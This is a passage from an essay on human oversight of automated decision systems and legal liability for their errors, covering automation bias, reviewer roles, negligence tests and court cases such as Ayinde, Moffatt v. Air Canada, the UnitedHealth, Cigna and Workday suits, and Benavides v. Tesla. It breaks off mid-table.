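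Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores in sentencing partly because the judge in the Loomis case would have imposed the same sentence without them. Green replies that if a score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to see it, and if it does, the worries about its accuracy remain. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The detective may well have been careless, but this was also a case of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

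Green's evidence shows that human oversight is unreliable, but it can still prevent some errors. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff using the Allegheny child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price report in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that 93 percent of the fraud findings Michigan's system made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a person reviewed them. If the two sets of cases were comparable, which they may not have been, review prevented 490 false findings in every 1,000. But 440 in every 1,000 reviewed findings were still wrong, and better reviewers are unlikely to solve that problem. This case most strongly supports Green's argument, because a law that permits any system with a human reviewer would permit this one.

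### Nine jobs for one caseworker

Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for rarely explaining what they want the person overseeing an automated system to do. They identify nine roles that person could play, which the table applies to a welfare office.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, unusual cases and bias | Notices that the earnings belong to a stranger |
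| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts all decisions after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | Explains why a payment stopped |
| Dignitary | To show respect | Listens to the claimant in person |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame | Signs the decision |
| Stand-in | To show that someone did something, or to represent human values | Appears in the agency's brochure as its safeguard |
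| Friction | To slow decisions down | Waits a day before stopping a payment |
| Warm body | To preserve a job | Keeps a post that software could replace |
| Interface | To connect people with the system | Helps a claimant use the website |

One person can fill several of these oversight roles, but the roles can conflict. A caseworker who is there to slow decisions down has to take time, while correcting errors in thousands of files requires working quickly. Listening patiently to a claimant for an hour may respect the claimant's dignity without correcting any errors. An agency that mainly wants someone to blame doesn't need to give that person any power.

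Most experiments on oversight measure whether people make more accurate decisions, so they test only its corrective role. A poor result is evidence against oversight in that role, but claimants may still benefit from meeting someone who can explain a decision.

### Warnings and explanations

The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to protect the people affected. Articles 14 and 26 address the first three fairly directly, but they have less influence over a reviewer's intentions.

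The easiest way to comply with the awareness duty is a warning, but the evidence that warnings work is weak. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, who tested the kind of warning that the Wisconsin court had ordered and found limited effects. Training seems more promising if it shows people the system's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias. Training does not eliminate the bias, however, and wrong suggestions misled even physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI.

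Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In a 2021 study that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients based on written descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and a correct answer brings a reward.

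These results are compatible if an explanation helps only when it makes checking easier. An explanation such as "High risk because of irregular income" sounds sensible but gives a caseworker nothing to check, whereas "The employer's record has a different date of birth" gives a fact the caseworker can look up in a minute.

### Deciding first

Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the person has made a preliminary decision. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people used algorithms, and the EDPS suggests it for work that is not urgent. It forces a caseworker to open the file, so it should make them less likely to accept a recommendation without looking at the case.

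Requiring people to decide before they see the system's advice helps less when they examine the case but then defer to the advice anyway. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study made their own estimates first, yet when they switched to the AI's answer, the change was still harmful more often than helpful. Deciding first also saves little labour, since people must do the whole job before seeing the advice. But it leaves a record of unaided decisions, which a regulator investigating automation bias would otherwise lack for comparison.

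The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated problems that interrupt routine work, but gives no figures on how many more errors they help people catch. Asking caseworkers which document supports a decision might make them look for one, but they would probably tick a box marked "I have considered all the evidence" out of habit.

### Planted errors

Airport security software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends planting errors in this way to keep reviewers alert, but it reports no detection rates.

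Planted errors would also let an agency estimate how often its reviewers catch mistakes, which is hard to do with real files. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, 1,000 files contain only about ten errors, and nobody knows which files they are in. Suppose the agency adds 50 fictional claims with known mistakes and the reviewer catches 15. The agency can then estimate the catch rate at 30 percent without waiting for claimants to suffer and complain. It also needs fictional claims that the software has judged correctly, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 mistakes.

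This method tests only for the kinds of error an agency has thought to plant, and staff may learn to recognise the fictional claims. A reviewer who catches a forged payslip might still miss a legal mistake that affects every file in the same way, such as Robodebt's averaging.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS also discusses having two people review important decisions. Whether this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. The table uses the same imaginary welfare agency and its 1,000 cases, and is based on the assumptions that the second reviewer is as good as the first and that the two make mistakes independently.

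| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 50 | 880 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 51 | 97 | 854 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 9 | 3 | 906 |

Letting either reviewer overturn the software catches the most errors but gives the worst total. Requiring both to agree gives the best total but leaves 91 of the 100 errors in place. If a wrongful cut-off does far more harm than an overpayment, the agency might still prefer to let either reviewer overturn the software.

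It is optimistic to assume that the two reviewers are independent, because both see the same output and may trust it for the same reasons. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The EDPS describes a form of double review in which two people judge the case without knowing each other's answers. If one of them also didn't see the software's output, the agency would get something closer to an independent second opinion.

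### Time and permission to disagree

Reviewers need enough time to open a file, but the findings on time pressure are too mixed to conclude that more time will prevent over-reliance. A legal minimum review time is still worth having because it would rule out reviews too short to be real, though it would not guarantee careful ones.

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Polish public employment offices sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but many had heavy workloads and too little training. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides, so extra time alone would not have been enough for advisers in those offices to exercise effective oversight.

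The EDPS argues that reviewers will use their authority only if they do not fear being punished for it. Employers can also discourage overrides by requiring paperwork. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, though this may also prevent some bad ones. Green lists the county's rule among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or override a recommendation would treat both choices the same.

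Freedom to override a recommendation is not enough if reviewers have priorities other than fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), whose study the EDPS summarises, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some decided without AI, while others received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Even if a bank promised never to punish overrides, its loan officers might use their freedom to protect its profits. The EDPS's condition about intentions therefore matters, but it is also the hardest of its conditions to write into law.

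### Green's alternative

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human oversight.

Requiring a justification before an automated system is approved puts the burden on the organisation with the money and the data. For a sepsis warning system, that is the hospital that buys it rather than the doctors who use it. But approval depends on honest evidence, and Robodebt officials misled both the cabinet and the Ombudsman. Publishing the justification would help. If Robodebt's had been published, a welfare lawyer could have checked the averaging method against a claimant's payslips.

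Deciding what an agency should have to prove is harder. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: people can take over when the system fails, they can also catch its errors, or they and the system together outperform either alone. Suppose the imaginary agency's staff decided 800 of 1,000 cases correctly unaided and 880 with the software, while the software alone decided 900 correctly. Green would bar an algorithm unless the evidence showed both that oversight was effective and that the algorithm improved human decisions. This software improves the staff's decisions, but their oversight is arguably ineffective because it makes the software's results worse. If the agency then had to return to unaided staff, 80 more people in every 1,000 would receive a wrong decision.

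A better rule would compare all three options and give more weight to the mistakes that do the most harm. It would also require the agency to repeat the test, since reviewers who are alert during a two-week trial may stop checking carefully after a year of accurate outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. The cost would be easier to justify for a national benefits system than for a company that hires six supervisors a year. Several small employers using the same product could share one trial if their recruiters worked under similar conditions.

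## Is someone who follows a wrong machine output legally at fault?

Oversight rules are meant to prevent wrong decisions. Once a wrong decision has injured someone, the usual legal question is whether the person who approved it was negligent.

Suppose hospital software recommends drug doses, and a pharmacist approves one that is too high. A patient who sues the pharmacist has to prove four things:

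- **Duty:** the pharmacist owed the patient reasonable care, which is rarely in doubt in a hospital.
- **Breach:** the pharmacist took less care than a reasonable pharmacist would have taken.
- **Causation:** proper care would have prevented the harm.
- **Damage:** the patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

A pharmacist can follow a wrong software output and badly hurt someone without being legally at fault. But sincere trust in the software is not a defence, because the legal test is whether that trust was reasonable.

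Whether a professional is at fault for following a wrong output can depend on which test the court uses. According to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), American malpractice law traditionally looked to what other physicians normally do, but some states now ask what a reasonable physician would do. If most pharmacists approve the software's doses without reading them, the older test may excuse a pharmacist who does the same, but under the newer test a court could find the whole profession careless.

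### A check that costs $20

American judges sometimes assess breach using a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* explains that, under this formula, a person is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a check takes the pharmacist 15 minutes and costs $20. The software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the check catches half of those errors, and each error costs $10,000. The check is then worth

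0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100

per case, five times what it costs, so skipping it looks careless.

That conclusion depends on how good the check is. A pharmacist who catches fewer than one error in ten saves less than $20 per case, so a rote check may not be worth doing. Wrong corrections also reduce the benefit. If a pharmacist wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct doses, and each of those mistakes costs $10,000, the loss is $98 per case, which cuts the net benefit from $100 to $2.

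Even if skipping the check was careless, the patient might lose on causation. Courts usually ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and showing that a check catches exactly half of all errors isn't enough by itself to meet that standard. The patient needs evidence about this particular dose, for instance that someone had typed the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms and that the chart showed the mistake. Without such evidence, every injured patient could lose even though checking would have spared half of them.

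### When the employer allows no time

Now suppose the hospital gives the pharmacist 100 doses to approve in an eight-hour shift. Checking them all would take 25 hours. By not paying for the checks, the hospital saves $2,000 a shift and can expect $10,000 in avoidable harm, so its decision looks clearly negligent under the formula.

The pharmacist's position is different, because nobody can do 25 hours' work in eight. A reasonable pharmacist could still check the most dangerous drugs first, warn the managers in writing, and refuse to approve an obviously wrong dose. A pharmacist who approves ten times the normal dose of morphine may be negligent even with only five minutes to check it. If an error takes 15 minutes to find, the hospital seems mostly at fault.

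Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a similar clinic. It buys software that outperforms its doctors, reduces their job to reviewing the outputs, and then gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. They expect most of these doctors to end up accepting whatever the software suggests, and they question whether the doctors should bear the full liability. (Whether the patient can claim from the clinic or the software's maker is a separate matter.)

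### Following the software or overriding it

Doctors worry about being sued whether they follow a machine's advice or reject it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines a colleague who trusts a machine's assessment of a patient, and the patient then dies by suicide. The psychiatrist concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Other physicians in that study feared legal trouble if they departed from the software's advice. Htin describes the same dilemma for social workers. If they override a risk score and a tragedy follows, they face blame for ignoring the data, but if they follow a discriminatory score, they face blame for enforcing bias.

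Some legal scholars expected the law to favour doctors who reject unusual AI advice, since doctors who give standard care are usually safer from lawsuits. Tobia and colleagues tested this on potential jurors in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. The researchers analysed ratings from 1,356 people after excluding about a third of the original sample, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

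Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judges.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
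|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the high dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the high dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American participants rated a doctor who followed an AI's advice to give five times the standard dose as more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. In 2023, the difference was no longer significant.

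Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the earlier findings have held up over time. The pattern has held, but the effect is much smaller. For either dose, the AI's support raised the American rating by 1.22 points in 2020 but by only 0.42 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the two samples could also differ in other ways.

The doctors who accepted the advice followed a system that turned out to be wrong for the patient. That is not necessarily over-reliance, because the only evidence of the mistake in the story was the size of the high dose. Still, this suggests that a doctor who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to agree with the software, especially when it recommends the usual treatment.

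### Disagreeing with software that was right

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. The study compared radiologists who missed something while using AI with radiologists who had no AI. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had failed to spot bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

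In every version of the story, the radiologist missed a bleed. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. A correct warning is legitimate evidence against someone who ignored it, but jurors know that this warning was correct, whereas a radiologist sees many warnings and has to work out which are false.

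Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that do contain a bleed. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut support for the patient from a half to a third. A hospital that measures its software's errors may therefore help its doctors in court as well as its patients.

In the team's next experiment, a radiologist wrongly concluded that a scan showed no bleeding, although an AI had correctly flagged it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did so when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

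This gives hospitals a legal reason to make radiologists decide before they see the software's answer. Some researchers also recommend this practice to counter automation bias. The experiment cannot show whether jurors cared about the independent first reading or just the extra effort. It also measured how careful the radiologist looked, and one who reads every scan twice without much attention would look careful too.

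Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. A radiologist who thinks a flagged scan is clean can order another test to be safe, but this causes the patient worry and discomfort and raises costs for everyone.

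All these participants read short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are still too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study instead, so courts have hardly begun to decide whether automation bias makes a doctor's mistake more excusable.

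### Errors that the user cannot foresee

Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that negligence law is poorly suited to people who use AI. Negligence assumes that a reasonable person could have foreseen a danger and avoided it. But people often use AI because it finds patterns they cannot see, so they may be unable to tell a good output from a bad one in a given case. People also have limited attention and slow reactions, which the law cannot change by demanding more care. Selbst expected injured people to lose lawsuits regularly because they could not trace the harm to anyone's careless decision.

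Htin makes a similar point with the Hand formula. If software detects tumours from patterns too subtle for human eyes, a doctor cannot verify its answer. The burden of checking is in effect infinite, so failing to check isn't negligent. Htin also worries that courts will assume that somebody must have been careless because an accident happened.

The argument is strongest for a single output that nobody could have checked. Like Andreas Matthias's argument about learning machines, it is weaker when an organisation decides to use a system whose failure rate it can measure. It also does not cover easily found errors, such as the stranger's earnings in the welfare case.

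### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Htin reports that she was streaming a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

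Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, which is harder to prove than the ordinary carelessness that supports a claim for compensation. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, so no jury decided how much of the fault was hers.

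Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge", meaning a person who absorbs the legal consequences of a machine's failure and so shields the organisations behind it. Giorgetti and colleagues credit the term to Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang. It is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone. Htin argues that attention fades when people passively watch a system that usually works, so people cannot meet a legal requirement of constant vigilance.

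That explains why a driver's mind might wander after an hour. It is a weaker excuse for watching a show, which Vasquez chose to do. But Uber faced no criminal charge, though it designed a job that made inattention likely and did too little to detect it. Both can be at fault, and Vasquez's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's.

The description also fits criminal cases better than civil ones. An employer or insurer often pays the damages when an employee is negligent, as Uber paid Herzberg's family, but the employee has to serve any probation personally. Doctors are in between, since insurance may cover the damages but not the harm to their reputation.

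### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers who file citations that a language model invented. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice considered the conduct of two sets of English lawyers. In the first case, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man, but denied using AI. The judges thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or lied about not using AI. Either would be contempt of court, but they chose not to start contempt proceedings and referred her and the solicitor in her case to their regulators. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on research his own client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the matter.

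The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or rely on someone else's. Negligence alone is not contempt, but it can lead to a costs order. The court also said a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough.

American courts imposed heavier penalties in 2026. *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) concerned two immigration lawyers whose brief was written by someone without a licence to practise. At the hearing, the Ninth Circuit judges learned that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in the brief. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both for six months, largely because they had repeatedly made false statements about the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals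 then suspended one of them from the immigration courts, also for six months. In Mississippi, a federal judge removed all four lawyers on both sides of a case for "blindly relying on technology", Steptoe reports.

Dishonesty was also a major factor in Ohio, where the state's highest court suspended a lawyer indefinitely on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and ignored court orders, so the case doesn't show what penalty invented citations alone would bring.

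In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal court considered a brief to which a lawyer had added quotations using AI during breaks in another trial. He meant his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he already had. The court held that his plan would have been improper even if it had worked, because a lawyer must personally read the cases that an argument depends on. It also considered delegation less appropriate because he was busy. The lawyer had to pay $1,500. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

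Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules, but fined only two of them. The judge spared the third, a local lawyer, because he had received the brief at the last minute, though the lack of time did not remove his duty.

### Why the stricter rule suits lawyers

A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a public database. If that costs $5 and a false citation costs the court and the other side $10,000, the check pays for itself as long as more than one citation in 2,000 is false. It would therefore be worthwhile even with software far more reliable than the tools that caused these cases. Reading the case takes longer, but lawyers had to do that before AI existed. A radiologist has no such database for checking a machine's reading of a scan, and a second look at the scan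 can also be wrong.

Lawyers also have more control over their work than the hospital pharmacist. They usually choose their own tools, and they can ask for more time or leave out a citation they haven't read. These rulings enforce duties to the court, so nobody has to prove that a false citation changed the result. This avoids the difficulty of proving causation that an injured patient faces.

The courts have in effect adopted Helen Nissenbaum's complaint about using the computer as a scapegoat. They treat rubber-stamping as misconduct in itself and have shown little interest in automation bias as an excuse. But the judges in *Ayinde* looked beyond the person nearest the mistake. They cleared a paralegal who had followed instructions, after internal emails showed that she had not written a misleading letter sent in her name. They also asked the barrister's regulator to examine how the barrister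 had been supervised, and warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts would ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

The rule is harder to apply when software leaves something out. A lawyer can confirm every case in a brief and still not know that the software missed a recent ruling that favors the other side. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find it, and how much of that a reasonable lawyer should do is the same kind of question courts face with the pharmacist.

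## When must the organisation using the system, or its maker, pay?

A patient injured by a wrong dose will probably want to sue the pharmacist and also the hospital and the software company, which have more money and made most of the choices that led to the mistake. The hospital or the company might answer that the machine acted on its own.

### Blaming the machine

Air Canada came close to making this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, so Air Canada refused to pay him the difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims,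 awarded him C$650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission", as the law firm Lerners reports. Air Canada also said Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. Lawyers are paid to check information, and courts expect much more checking from those who use AI.

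The ruling does not make a company liable for everything its chatbot gets wrong. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false statement made without reasonable care to someone who was owed that care, relied on the statement and lost money. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, points out that this was a low-level decision with little analysis. Other courts do not have to follow it, and Air Canada never properly explained the argument that the tribunal rejected.

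Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. The law creates no new liability, so the injured person must still prove negligence or some other ground for the claim.

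Under California's AB 316, the hospital cannot argue in its defence that the software chose the dose on its own. It can still argue that it tested the software carefully and that nobody could have predicted the error, which is nearly the same defence. The law therefore stops companies from blaming the computer, as Helen Nissenbaum complained they did, but it does not solve the problem Andrew Selbst raised of errors that no user could have foreseen. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* traces the law's reasoning to the IBM slide and fairly describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

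### Suing the organisation that used the system

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer itself was careful. This requires a negligent employee, and software is not an employee. If the overworked pharmacist was not negligent, the patient cannot claim on this basis, but can still sue the hospital for its own negligence, for example in setting the workload or buying the software without testing it.

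The other main grounds for liability are breach of contract, if the organisation promised that a person would decide, and unlawful discrimination. American health insurers are defending several lawsuits over such promises.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the federal health insurance for older Americans. Its contracts said that its clinical staff and physicians decide what care to cover. In November 2023 customers sued, alleging that the company relied instead on nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar patients. They also allege that staff had to follow the program or risk dismissal.

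UnitedHealth insists that medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state rules on how these insurers decide insurance claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because a court can decide them by comparing what the company did with what it promised in its own documents. At this stage, he had to assume the allegations were true.

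He also excused the customers from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process. They allege that UnitedHealth issued new denials after customers won appeals, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that none would reach a court. A right to contest decisions gives people little protection if the organisation can repeat the decision each time it loses.

The best-known figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this is the alleged share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures are not enough to determine how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The overall error rate would be 0.18 percent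 if all of them were right, and 90 percent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

Better evidence may come from the company's records. The Minnesota court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its internal oversight of nH Predict, and about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how much care to cover. The company did not have to hand over the source code. That seems right for a contract claim, which depends more on what staff did with the output than on how the program produced it.

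The customers want compensation partly for overpaying for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). On this theory, customers whose denials were medically correct could still recover money, because they paid for a physician's decision and did not get one. This is one of the few legal claims that treat an accurate machine decision as a wrong in itself. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

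No court has found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. The customers have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives December 2027 as the approximate date the case will be ready for trial.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In the Cigna lawsuit, doctors signed the denials. The plaintiffs allege that a program called PxDx picked out claims that failed preset criteria, and that doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the files. They say Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

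The court has made one finding of fact, which went against three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that these three could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that the program never reviewed their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. They could still argue that the denials themselves were wrong. Patients can easily be mistaken about whether an algorithm was involved, because the insurer holds the records.

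Drozd let other plaintiffs continue with claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interests. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. The case may therefore decide whether a doctor's approval of a batch counts as an evaluation. This question is close to the European test of meaningful human involvement, but the requirement here comes from Cigna's own terms.

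This case has not reached trial either. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their class action request by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna reply in January 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and Humana faces one over nH Predict.

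### Workday as the employer's agent

Discrimination law can make an employer liable even if it was neither careless nor hostile. Under "disparate impact" rules, applicants need to show that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer must then justify the practice. An employer cannot avoid liability by saying that it bought the practice from a software company.

Derek Mobley sued the software company, Workday, instead. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down every time. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

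Workday was not going to employ Mobley, but federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject. She distinguished this from selling a tool that applies the employer's own criteria. If the laws did not cover vendors acting as agents, she reasoned, a vendor could secretly design software to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, and nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination because the employers would not know.

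Treating the vendor as the employer's agent fills one gap left by the problem of many hands, but it makes the vendor's liability depend on how each customer uses the software. If one employer lets the software reject people and another has recruiters read every application, Workday may be an agent of the first and not the second. Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions. Such a vendor has a reason to insist on human review, though it might be protected just as well if a recruiter signs off without reading the file.

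In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs were elsewhere, because the company allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday denies all the claims. The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether the company was any employer's agent.

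### Suing the maker for a defective product

Someone physically injured because of software may be able to sue its maker under product liability law. American courts mostly recognise three kinds of defect: an error in manufacturing the individual item, an unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer. Courts have disagreed about whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

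Makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and thirty years of experiments have made over-reliance easy to foresee. Suppose the dosing software displays ten times the normal dose of morphine with a green "approve" button. The maker could have made the program stop until a second person confirmed the dose. Instructing pharmacists in the manual to check every dose is a poor substitute, since warnings do little to reduce automation bias. Courts generally do not excuse a maker for giving a warning when it could reasonably have built a safer design.

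The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* heard a similar argument. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

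The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for defective design and failure to warn. It divided the fault as follows.

| | Share of fault | Share of $129 million in compensation | Punitive damages |
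|---|---|---|---|
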